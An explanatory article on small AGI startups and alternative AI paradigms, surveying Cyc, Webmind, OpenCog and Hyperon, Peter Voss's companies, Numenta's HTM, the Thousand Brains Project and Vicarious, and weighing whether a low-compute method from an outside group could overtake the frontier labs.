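# Small AGI startups and the risk of a breakthrough outside the leading labs' methods

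## What counts as an AGI startup and as a different paradigm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can learn and do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. It was a main goal of early AI research, but it proved so hard that most of the field turned to narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could do almost nothing else. From the 1980s to the 2010s, dozens of small ventures still openly tried to build a general machine intelligence, most of them by their own methods. The most capable AI of 2026 comes from a few very large companies, which all use much the same method. Researchers disagree about whether another method could still overtake it, perhaps one developed by a small group that nobody is watching. This matters to governments because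 rules written for a handful of companies with vast data centres may not reach a small group with a few computers.

### AGI and the organisations that aim at it

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined it as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tested AI models on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. GPT-5, a leading OpenAI model of that year, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as inconsistent, arguing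 that human thinking is itself general only in a limited sense.

How close AGI looks depends on how it is defined. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that no existing system qualified as AGI, because none could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. Superintelligence is a stricter term for AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every field. Transformative AI is any AI that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it thinks like a person.

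An AGI startup is a small, newly founded organisation whose stated aim is to build AGI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, counted 72 active AGI projects of all kinds in 37 countries, about half of them in private companies. Most were small to medium-sized, on a scale whose lowest class was about five full-time staff or fewer and whose highest began at about fifty. The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading systems, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. It separately listed groups that professed a focus on AGI but showed little sign of working on it. The search relied on public sources, mostly in English, so 72 is a lower bound.

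The projects ranged from Cyc, which Doug Lenat founded in 1984, to DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind and OpenAI began as AGI startups and grew into two of the largest AI developers in the world, so the label describes a stage in an organisation's life. University projects such as NARS, at Temple University in Philadelphia, are not startups, but Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many projects shared staff or parent organisations, and the companies' history is hard to understand without the academic work. Byrnes thinks that the path to AGI runs through researchers who publish small experiments, often under headings such as "robustness" or "adaptability", and a definition based on stated aims could miss many of them.

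### How the leading systems work

A frontier lab is one of the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models. A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic design and a basic way of learning. The dominant paradigm is the one that the frontier labs share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

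The design is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, chiefly text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a large language model (LLM) with broad knowledge. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Ratings from people determine the reward for helpfulness and tone, while a computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming. Developers have also trained recent models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing power per question and improves results on hard ones.

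Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pre-training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model is called its training compute. A small group can get a strong model for far less money through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a better one. Some researchers have needed only 1,000 such answers. But because distillation requires a better model, it cannot by itself produce one that surpasses the best existing models.

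By December 2026 the dominant paradigm had advanced considerably. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it working with the company's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments, and the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. Also on 20 November, the evaluation group METR published new measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work that go into AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder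 to measure. Models did worse on work that called for judgement than on coding. METR staff had some models design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### A family tree of methods

Whether a method counts as a different paradigm is a matter of degree. In May 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander offered a useful way to measure the difference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He lists the main discoveries that led to today's models and arranges them as an evolutionary tree, in which two methods are closely related if they share a recent ancestor.

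| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Learning by changing the connections between simple units |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Several layers of units, each feeding the next |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, with much more data and computing power |
| 2017 | Transformer and LLM | A design with an "attention" mechanism, which picks out the most relevant parts of the input |
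| 2022 | Chatbots | Reinforcement learning from people's ratings |
| 2024 | Step-by-step reasoning | Intermediate steps before the answer, and more computing power at the time of use |

The chatbots of competing companies are close relatives on this tree, and they share only a distant ancestor with most other descendants of the 1967 networks. So anyone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm still has to say where the new method would branch off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be an LLM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and also uses the dates to estimate roughly when the next big step might come.

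Three systems show how much alternatives can differ from the leading labs' methods. Mamba, a network design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, is a small departure. It replaces attention with a compact memory that it updates as it reads, which saves computation on long texts. Developers still train it in the usual way, to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Such a change can still matter. Byrnes points to measurements from 2020 in which transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, followed different curves of improvement as they grew. But a company that trains a leading model on Mamba's design still needs the same sort of data, chips and money, so it is reasonable to count it within the dominant paradigm.

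AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a deep neural network, as LLMs do, but it learned from neither text nor the games of human players. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. An LLM gets much of its ability early, by imitating what people have written, whereas AlphaZero had to work up to the level of a skilled human player and then needed little more training to go far beyond it. Other deep-learning systems that are not language models are closer to LLMs than AlphaZero is. Bengio and colleagues list image generators, robot controllers and predictors of protein structure among such systems. Some of the robot controllers take instructions in ordinary language.

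In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), several of them at the company VERSES, present a system without a neural network, designed to learn simple video games quickly. AXIOM takes in the screen one frame at a time and sorts the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size. It assigns each object to a type and matches its movement to one of a growing set of motion rules, such as falling or bouncing. Each rule is a linear formula, *next state = D × present state + b*, with its own values of *D* and *b*. Another component predicts which rule will apply next, using information such as the distance to the nearest object and the player's action. AXIOM learns by Bayesian updating, which revises its estimates a little with every new observation. It adds a component when the existing ones do not fit what appears on the screen, and periodically merges components that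 duplicate each other.

AXIOM outperformed well-known deep-learning agents on ten games made for the test, with 10,000 steps of play in each. The games consisted of single-coloured shapes with few interactions, and Heins and colleagues had not tried the program on the complicated control tasks common in the field. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn fast without a neural network in a small, orderly world, but very weak evidence about what the method could do at a larger scale.

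The tree is a simplification, because a method can belong to two branches, as an LLM joined to a logic program would. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides AGI research differently, into four categories: symbolic work, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules; emergentist work, in which intelligence is expected to arise from many simple interacting units; hybrids of the two; and universalist work, which starts from a mathematical ideal of an agent that could learn anything. For most purposes, the dominant paradigm can be defined as the combination of a large neural network, pre-training by prediction, reinforcement learning and very large training compute. A method that lacks one of these is partly outside the paradigm, and AXIOM, which lacks nearly all of them, is entirely outside it. A dark-horse paradigm is a method outside the dominant paradigm that few people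 expect to succeed and that reaches transformative AI first.

### Five claims that need separate evidence

The fear of a surprise from a small group usually comes as a single story. It contains at least five claims:

1. A better paradigm exists, one that would reach transformative AI sooner or more easily than the dominant paradigm.
2. Someone outside the frontier labs finds it first.
3. It needs little training compute.
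4. It goes from unimpressive to transformative quickly.
5. Its builders are unprepared on safety when that happens.

Byrnes comes close to asserting all five, but each could be true without the others. Alexander, for instance, allows that AGI may need a new paradigm but still expects the frontier labs to develop it. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, the labs would try the proposals they already have, and could give a promising one enormous computing power almost at once. The transformer itself came from researchers at Google.

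A small group might also find a better method but lack the money to use it. It would have to raise a great deal of money or sell itself to a larger company, as DeepMind did to Google in 2014, and either would attract attention. A method that needs little computing power is not necessarily powerful. AXIOM, for example, needs little and plays simple games. The worrying case is a powerful method that also needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, which would put the technology within reach of tens of thousands of groups.

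Takeoff, the transition from AI of modest ability to superintelligence, could be sudden without a new paradigm. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, systems descended from LLMs take over AI research and change the world within months. A new paradigm could also mature slowly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, although Alexander attributes most of the delay to scaling up, which the labs have since done.

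Byrnes already works on precautions for brain-like AI, which nobody yet knows how to build, so the inventors of a new method could have some safety work to draw on, but a frontier lab could be unprepared for what its own LLMs do. Either way, a sudden takeoff from an obscure method would make matters worse, because hardly anyone would have had a reason to prepare for that method.

The complete story requires all five claims to be true. If, for illustration, each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, it has about 3%. The chances have to be conditional because the claims support one another. An outsider, for example, is more likely to find and finish a method that runs on a single chip than one that needs a data centre. Some of the claims would also matter a good deal even if the others were false. A method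 that needed little training compute would weaken any law that identifies dangerous models by their training compute, even if a frontier lab found the method and took ten years to perfect it.

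## Startups built on logic and cognitive architectures, from the 1980s to today

The oldest AGI startups used methods that have little in common with today's large neural networks. One approach was to write down what people know as logical statements, from which a computer could draw conclusions. Another was to design a cognitive architecture, a set of parts such as memory, reasoning, attention and learning that would work together as a whole mind. Doug Lenat, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss each spent more than twenty years on work of this kind. All three set themselves deadlines, so we can compare what they expected with what happened.

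### Cyc: common sense written by hand

Lenat left a professorship at Stanford in late 1984 to start Cyc. His earlier programs had searched for new mathematical ideas with some success, but stalled once they had exhausted the rules of thumb he gave them. He concluded that a computer needs a lot of common sense before it can learn much by itself.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, held that a program needed common sense to understand text, yet reading was the obvious way to acquire common sense. He gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the police, but if "feared" were replaced with "advocated", they would take it to mean the demonstrators. Lenat did not think that statistics about words could settle such cases, though LLMs now handle them easily. His solution was to write roughly a million rules by hand. He expected Cyc to gather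 much of the rest itself from the mid-1990s, by reading and other forms of machine learning.

Cyc began at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies. In the mid-1990s it became a company, Cycorp, based in Austin, Texas. According to Cycorp, the project cost $100 million in its first decade and hundreds of millions in total.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show how Cyc reasons with a small example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The answer takes six rules:

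1. A person's daughter is one of their children.
2. People love their children.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
5. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
6. People smile when something makes them happy.

In Cyc each rule is a logical formula. The rule that all parents love their children is *∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ parent(x, y) ⇒ loves(x, y))*, where ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". To answer the question, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. It first combines rules 1 and 2 to conclude that people love their daughters, and therefore that this person loves this girl. Rules 3 and 4 imply that the person knows she has accomplished something significant. The person is therefore happy (rule 5) and smiling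 (rule 6), which contradicts the assumption. The program answers yes, and can print all the steps as its explanation.

This is a strong argument but not a proof, because every rule has exceptions. Some parents, for example, do not love their children. The risk of error grows with the length of the chain, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step had a 98% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have only about a 13% chance. Cyc therefore looks for arguments on both sides of a question and compares them. It also assigns each rule to particular contexts. The rule that you cannot see other people's hearts, for instance, holds in an office but not during heart surgery.

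Speed was a harder problem. Cyc's language can express almost anything that English can, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, but nobody has found a general algorithm that reasons quickly in so rich a logic. Cycorp instead wrote special-purpose reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One follows chains of location to answer questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. A general theorem prover, which could in principle reason about anything, remained as a last resort until the staff noticed it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc's abilities therefore depended on how many special cases its staff had covered.

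By 1995 Cyc contained about a million hand-written rules covering 100,000 concepts and had taken about 100 person-years of work. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years and contained tens of millions of statements. Yuxi Liu's critical history of the project, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the number of statements at about 30 million and the cost at $200 million. These figures imply that the staff added about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that. The averages are crude, since some statements are much harder to write than others. But if the first million rules had been the critical mass that Lenat hoped for, output per person should have risen many times over rather than by about half.

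Cyc can answer common-sense questions on an ordinary laptop, so if it had succeeded, it would have been a powerful method that needed very little computing power. Building it took skilled work by about fifty people over four decades. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell. A project of this kind is therefore unlikely to finish suddenly and surprise people.

Cyc seldom faced an outside test. One exception was the pilot of Project Halo, started in 2002 by Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Cycorp and two other teams spent six months encoding 70 pages of chemistry. Their programs then answered 30% to 50% of the related questions from a first-year college-level exam, including questions the teams had not seen. Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo* calls the results comparable to those of people, but gives the cost as $10,000 per page, which would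 come to $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook.

Lenat repeatedly pushed back his deadlines for Cyc. In 1985, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd planned in *CYC* to build the knowledge base over the next decade. Halfway through, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued in *CYC*, a midterm report, that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where machine learning could take over. In 2001 he expected internet volunteers to bring it to 100 million statements by 2007, more than three times what it had in the 2020s. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge, such as finance and cancer medicine. Cyc still did not meet his earlier standard of a system that would go on to learn for itself.

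That article was written because a new company, Lucid, had begun to sell Cyc's abilities. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, and with banks to detect insider trading. In one case Cyc found in an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, and inferred that they knew each other. Lenat wanted computers to have this kind of common sense, though software with a list of warning signs like this one could have done the same.

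Lenat died in 2023. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Stephen Wolfram (2023), the creator of the software Mathematica, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but recalled that he had never managed to use it himself. In their joint paper that year, Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with LLMs so that each could check the other. A user might distrust an LLM's answer if no logical argument supported it, or a logical conclusion if nothing people had written resembled it.

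Cycorp survived by changing its product. It still advertises "human-like" reasoning, but in 2026 it sells hospitals software for billing, staffing and forecasting what care patients will need after they leave. Cycorp says one program reads insurers' refusals to pay and drafts the hospital's reply. In *The Next Generation of Enterprise AI*, the company claims more than 200 hospitals as customers.

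### Webmind, 1997 to 2001

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had also taught psychology and computer science, wanted to build a mind from many small programs, which he called agents. They would recognise patterns in one another, create new agents and gradually organise themselves into something intelligent. He also hoped that such a program, by reading and writing online, would turn the whole internet into a "global brain". He began writing the code in 1997, and the company that became Webmind got its first funding in early 1998, from the family of one of its six founders.

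*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) describes how Webmind raised money. Its first funding was enough for a few months. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted wealthy readers as investors, and a loan from a friend kept the company going until a small Chicago venture capital firm invested. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the bank UBS, later invested a substantial sum and became chief executive. During this period, the internet boom, few of the investors understood what they were paying for. One partner at the Chicago firm told potential investors that even if the company failed, they would have a good story to tell at parties. At its peak, Webmind employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil.

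The company's software, the AI Engine, divided its agents into modules for reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and feelings and goals. Some agents worked a little like a neural network, finding loose associations between ideas to guide the reasoning module. Others evolved new concepts, which the reasoning module then evaluated. Pei Wang contributed much of the reasoning, and his own system, NARS, later became a university project.

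The staff first tried to teach the engine language from texts alone. This worked poorly, so they added rules written by linguists and planned to have it learn through experience, like a child, in a simple world of computer files. It might then understand moving house by analogy with moving a file between folders. Goertzel admitted in April 2001 that this part did not work yet.

Version 0.5, at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the modules together across many machines. Its hundreds of settings affected one another and needed careful tuning, but the system was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and so too slow for the experiments that would have found the right settings. The full system had 750,000 lines of Java. An engineer rewrote the most important parts in 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, and Goertzel expected this to solve much of the problem.

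Webmind ran out of money and closed on 2 April 2001, after an overseas media firm cancelled a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging the transfer. In its announcement, Webmind said it had scheduled the AI Engine, which was to have human-level intelligence, for completion in mid-2002. Goertzel's account suggests that the company had almost no chance of meeting that date even with the investment, because the staff had not begun to teach the engine with about a year to go.

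Webmind's best practical result was the Market Predictor, which forecast share indices and currencies from the news and past prices. The company reported that the product made a healthy profit for a small hedge fund during the market turmoil of 2001, but gave no figures. The Market Predictor needed only a simpler system built on some of the AI Engine's ideas, so even if it worked, that would be weak evidence for the full design.

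### OpenCog and Hyperon

By June 2001, Goertzel and about a dozen former colleagues were seeking funding for a new company that would analyse gene and protein data, according to Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001). His next AGI venture, Novamente, continued work on the engine, and some of its code went into OpenCog, an open-source project that anyone could join. The current version of the design is called Hyperon. Many details have changed, but four components have remained.

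The Atomspace is a shared memory in the form of a graph. Its nodes stand for things and concepts, and its links for relationships, such as "herons are birds". A link can also point to another link, so the graph can hold a statement about a statement, such as "Anna believes that herons are birds". All the other components read from this graph and write their results back to it.

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain links. Each link has a strength, which is roughly the proportion of cases in which it holds, and a confidence, which rises with the amount of evidence. Suppose that 80% of the animals at a pond are birds (*A → B*) and that 90% of birds can fly (*B → C*). To estimate how many of the pond's animals can fly, PLN also uses the overall proportions in its memory. Say that 20% of all animals are birds and 30% of all animals can fly. One of its basic rules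 is:

*s(A → C) = s(A → B) × s(B → C) + (1 − s(A → B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B → C)) / (1 − s(B))*

The first part of the formula covers the pond's birds and gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part covers its other animals. Among all animals that are not birds, (0.30 − 0.18) / 0.80, or 15%, can fly. Non-birds make up a fifth of the pond's animals, so they add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which brings the estimate to 75%. The rule assumes that birds at this pond are as likely to be able to fly as birds elsewhere. If most of them are ducklings, the estimate will be too high, and the system will need more evidence or a more specific rule.

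MOSES learns small programs from data, such as a program that uses medical measurements to predict which patients will recover. It starts with a very simple program, changes parts of it to produce many variants, and scores each variant by how well it fits the data. It then estimates which combinations of changes tend to score well and tries similar ones. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so MOSES rewrites every program in a simplified standard form to avoid wasted effort. The best program becomes the starting point for another round.

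The last component, Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), allocates attention. A graph with millions of items allows far more inferences than any computer could try, so ECAN gives the items an artificial currency. An item earns currency when it is useful for a goal, pays rent to stay in active memory, and passes some of its currency to linked items. The system focuses its reasoning on the items with the most currency. A separate, longer-term balance determines which items it can forget.

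Goertzel is betting that these methods will make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, ECAN can narrow the search when PLN has too many possible next steps, and MOSES can find a pattern that PLN then compares with everything else in the graph. Unlike Cyc, the system would learn most of what it knows. But Goertzel acknowledges in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* (2026) that a design with so many parts produces its big gain in intelligence only when they all work together. This makes the idea hard to fund. It also makes it hard to test, because a disappointing result can always mean that some component is not ready yet.

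OpenCog's 2011 timeline projected full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. In January 2019 Linas Vepstas, one of its original developers, described the state of the project and compared AGI research to astronomy, which anyone can take up with binoculars but where important discoveries require something as expensive as the Hubble telescope. By then OpenCog had produced chatbots, characters in virtual worlds and some work with robots. Its components still did not form a single system that could build up broad knowledge by itself, and the Atomspace ran poorly across many computers.

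Vepstas's comparison suggests that the project mainly lacked resources. That is plausible, since the engine had been too slow since Webmind. But one would expect to hear the same explanation if the design were wrong, and only a much larger trial could show which was the problem. If he is right, a small group using this method would have to grow large before it could succeed.

Goertzel has since tried to get those resources. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, which raised money by selling a digital token and develops a decentralised network for running AI. It and its partners have built much of the infrastructure for Hyperon, including a version of the Atomspace that runs across many machines and a programming language called MeTTa. The wider project now also uses neural networks, the approach it once competed with. Its agent OmegaClaw combines an LLM with Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic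 reasoning, and another project, FabricPC, trains neural networks by a non-standard method.

In 2026 Goertzel announced another organisation, OpenBGI, and wrote that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, though it could easily take three to four years. He is not very worried about predictions of AGI doom and wants the technology to be open to everyone. Part of his argument for urgency is that bigger LLMs are bringing diminishing gains, but METR's measurements from November 2026 show public models improving quickly at the work that goes into AI research. He also reports breakthroughs with OmegaClaw but gives no measurements, and says his team is still building the full human-level architecture.

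The dates that he and his projects gave in 2001 and 2011 both passed without human-level AGI, so the new date deserves little weight by itself. Still, of the three founders, he has most clearly kept AGI as his main business. The line of research continued after Webmind failed.

### Adaptive AI, SmartAction and Aigo

Peter Voss trained in electronics and built a software company that grew to 400 people and went public in seven years, according to CXOTalk's *Peter Voss, Aigo.ai*. He then spent years studying how intelligence develops in people, and helped coin the term AGI. In December 2001 he founded Adaptive AI to develop a general-purpose AI engine that could also make money, according to the biographical note *About Peter Voss*.

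Adaptive AI completed its first engine in 2008. Voss then launched SmartAction to sell it as a system that answers telephone calls for businesses. Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss* dates the launch to 2008, but CXOTalk dates the company to 2009. SmartAction gave Voss a product based on his own engine that customers would pay for, which Webmind never had. But the staff spent their time on solutions for particular customers, and Voss later said that AGI research had "essentially halted".

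In 2014 he started another company, AGI Innovations. Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI* describes a 30-month plan to combine his earlier results in a prototype of a second engine. The prototype was meant to understand language in depth and connect words with what it perceived. The plan also included exploring metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Four million dollars is a small sum for such a goal, about 4% of what Cycorp says Cyc cost in its first ten years.

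Voss has disclosed less about how his software works than Lenat or Goertzel. The engine of his latest company, Aigo, stores concepts in a graph and updates it during a conversation. An LLM normally needs further training to learn a new fact permanently. If a customer of a flower shop mentions that her sister Maria loves tulips, Aigo's program identifies Maria as a person and links her to the customer and to tulips. When the customer later asks for a present for Maria, the program can follow those links and suggest tulips. Goertzel's systems use a graph in a similar way, but Voss puts much more emphasis on learning from a single statement while the system is in use.

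The 30 months would have ended around the start of 2017. The work produced another commercial product, a chatbot for businesses. When Intel interviewed Voss for its technology podcast, Aigo was selling this "chat bot with a brain" to companies such as the florist 1-800-Flowers, while still working towards AGI. His companies' clearest achievement is commercial, since they twice turned an engine meant for general intelligence into a service that businesses would buy. Neither service showed anything close to the full range of human abilities. Voss did not give up on AGI, but each time the product that paid for the research was much narrower than the research itself, and the first time it stopped the research altogether.

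## Startups built on theories of the brain, from 2005

Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George thought the human brain already contained the design for a general intelligence, and that researchers should learn how it works before trying to build one. They were most interested in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception, language and planning. Ordinary neural networks also borrow from the brain, but their units are far simpler than nerve cells. In 2005 Hawkins and George founded Numenta with the businesswoman Donna Dubinsky to write software that followed the biology more closely. George left to start Vicarious in 2010 with the entrepreneur Scott Phoenix.

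### Numenta and hierarchical temporal memory

Hawkins was already known for the PalmPilot, a handheld computer. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he described the neocortex as a memory that constantly predicts the next sensory input. Numenta turned this idea into a method called hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). Most of the published results came from the second of its several versions.

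HTM represents each input as a pattern of activity across many columns, each a small stack of cells. A typical network has 2,048 columns, of which only about 40 are active at once. Patterns with so few active parts are called sparse, and they are very hard to confuse. There are about 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 40 columns out of 2,048. Two random patterns share an average of about 0.8 columns (40 × 40 / 2,048), and the chance that they share ten or more is roughly one in a billion. The network can therefore recognise a familiar pattern even when noise has changed much of it.

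The columns represent the current input, and the choice of cells within them represents what came before. Suppose a network has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter C activates the same 40 columns in both, but different cells in those columns, so the network can predict D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. With 32 cells per column, it has 32⁴⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) ways to represent C in different contexts.

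The predictions come from a detailed model of the cell. A real nerve cell receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites. An HTM cell has similar branches, each connected to a group of other cells. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015), by Numenta's researchers, explains that a branch becomes active when enough of those cells fire at the same moment. This puts the branch's own cell into a "predictive state" without making it fire. If the next input activates the cell's column, the predicted cell fires first and stops the column's other cells from firing. If none of the column's cells were in a predictive state, they all fire. Hawkins and his colleague Subutai Ahmad proposed in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015) that real nerve cells use most of their connections for this kind of prediction.

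In HTM, connections that led to a correct prediction grow stronger, and those that led to a wrong one grow weaker. Bouhadjar, Wouters and colleagues, who built a more lifelike version of HTM, stress in *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) that these rules are local and work continuously. The usual training of a neural network instead calculates an error at the output and sends corrections back through every layer, mostly before anyone uses the network.

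A system that always predicts the next input can also notice when something unusual happens. HTM's basic measure is:

*anomaly score = 1 − (active columns that the network predicted) / (all active columns)*

If the network predicts 30 of the 40 active columns, the score is 0.25. Some data streams are always erratic, so Numenta's detector compared recent scores with the stream's usual ones and raised an alarm only if the recent scores were exceptionally high. The company sold the method in a product called Grok, which is unrelated to the later chatbot.

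Anomaly detection was HTM's best application. In 2015 Numenta released a public test that used 58 data streams, such as server workloads, and gave extra credit for early detection. On the company's scoreboard, HTM scored about 70 out of 100. A simple rule that flags values far from the recent average scored about 40, and random guessing scored 11. One outside entry did as well as HTM. These are good results, but Numenta designed both the test and the method for the same kind of data.

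*Continuous online sequence learning* compared HTM with several statistical methods and with LSTMs, which were then the leading neural networks for sequences. In one experiment the programs had to predict the number of taxi passengers in New York two and a half hours ahead. HTM was about as accurate as the best of the others. The researchers then altered the data to simulate fewer passengers on weekday mornings and more at night. HTM learned from every new figure and regained its accuracy sooner than the LSTM, which the researchers retrained at intervals.

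HTM was thus competitive on streams of numbers that keep changing. This was far from AGI, and over the next few years ordinary neural networks improved enormously with more data and computing power, while Numenta never demonstrated a similar gain for HTM. HTM's name refers to a hierarchy of networks whose higher levels were meant to learn slower and more abstract patterns, but the main tests used a single level. Some outside researchers still develop the idea. For example, *A Neuromorphic Model of Learning Meaningful Sequences with Long-Term Memory* (2025) bases a new memory system on HTM's columns and dendrites.

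Around 2019 Numenta began to apply sparsity to standard neural networks, removing most of a network's connections and allowing only a few units to be active at once. If one connection in ten remains and one unit in ten is active, the computer does only about one multiplication in a hundred. The actual speedup is usually smaller, because most chips are designed to multiply full tables of numbers. In 2020 the company reported that a sparse network for recognising spoken words ran about 50 times faster on a programmable chip than the ordinary version, with no loss of accuracy. By 2023 its main business was the kind of AI that Hawkins had hoped to replace, and it was selling software to run LLMs on ordinary processors.

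### The Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins had meanwhile extended his theory. The neocortex contains many thousands of similar units called cortical columns, which are much larger than the columns in HTM. In his view, each cortical column learns complete models of objects, and the columns vote on what the senses are perceiving. Work on Monty, a program based on this theory, began in 2021, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025). In January 2025 Numenta turned the project into an independent non-profit under Viviane Clay.

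Monty learns by moving a sensor over an object. On a coffee mug, for example, the sensor detects only a small patch at a time, such as a piece of the rim, and Monty stores the patch's shape and colour with its location on the mug. To recognise the mug later, Monty starts with many hypotheses, each an object in a particular orientation. For each one, it predicts what the sensor should find after the next movement, then raises or lowers the evidence for that hypothesis depending on how well the prediction matches. Several modules with their own sensors can compare hypotheses, which speeds up recognition. Monty can also choose its movements, for instance by moving straight to where a handle would distinguish a mug from a bowl.

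*Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports tests on a standard set of 77 household objects. Monty recognised objects in new orientations and discovered symmetries, such as those of a bowl, on its own. It also learned new objects without forgetting old ones. A deep network tends to forget because new training changes weights that also hold earlier knowledge, whereas Monty changes only its model of the object in front of it, and only at the sensor's location. Monty needed much less computation to learn than the deep networks in the comparison, and compared well at recognition too. The project designed Monty to learn without labels but left experiments on this for later.

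These are promising results for a robot that has to learn about new objects quickly, but they cover a small part of what people can do. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) present the approach as both an alternative and a complement to deep learning. The team has since tried Monty on robots and ultrasound, and has worked on objects composed of other objects, such as a mug with a logo. The Thousand Brains Project's goals for 2026 were to attract more contributors, build a platform and add capabilities (*2026 and Beyond*, 2025). At the project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people were still asking the team how Monty would manage planning and abstract thought, and whether it would work at a large scale. Twenty years after Hawkins founded Numenta, the published evidence for his approach still came mainly from recognising objects.

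### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA experiment

Vicarious set out to build AI that learns like a person, and attracted some of the best-known investors in technology, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. It began with vision. Its main invention, the recursive cortical network (RCN), is a generative model, which means that it contains a description of how letters or other objects produce an image. To read an image, it works backwards to the most probable cause:

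*P(letters | image) ∝ P(image | letters) × P(letters)*

An interpretation of an image as certain letters is more probable if those letters would be likely to produce the image and were likely to occur in the first place.

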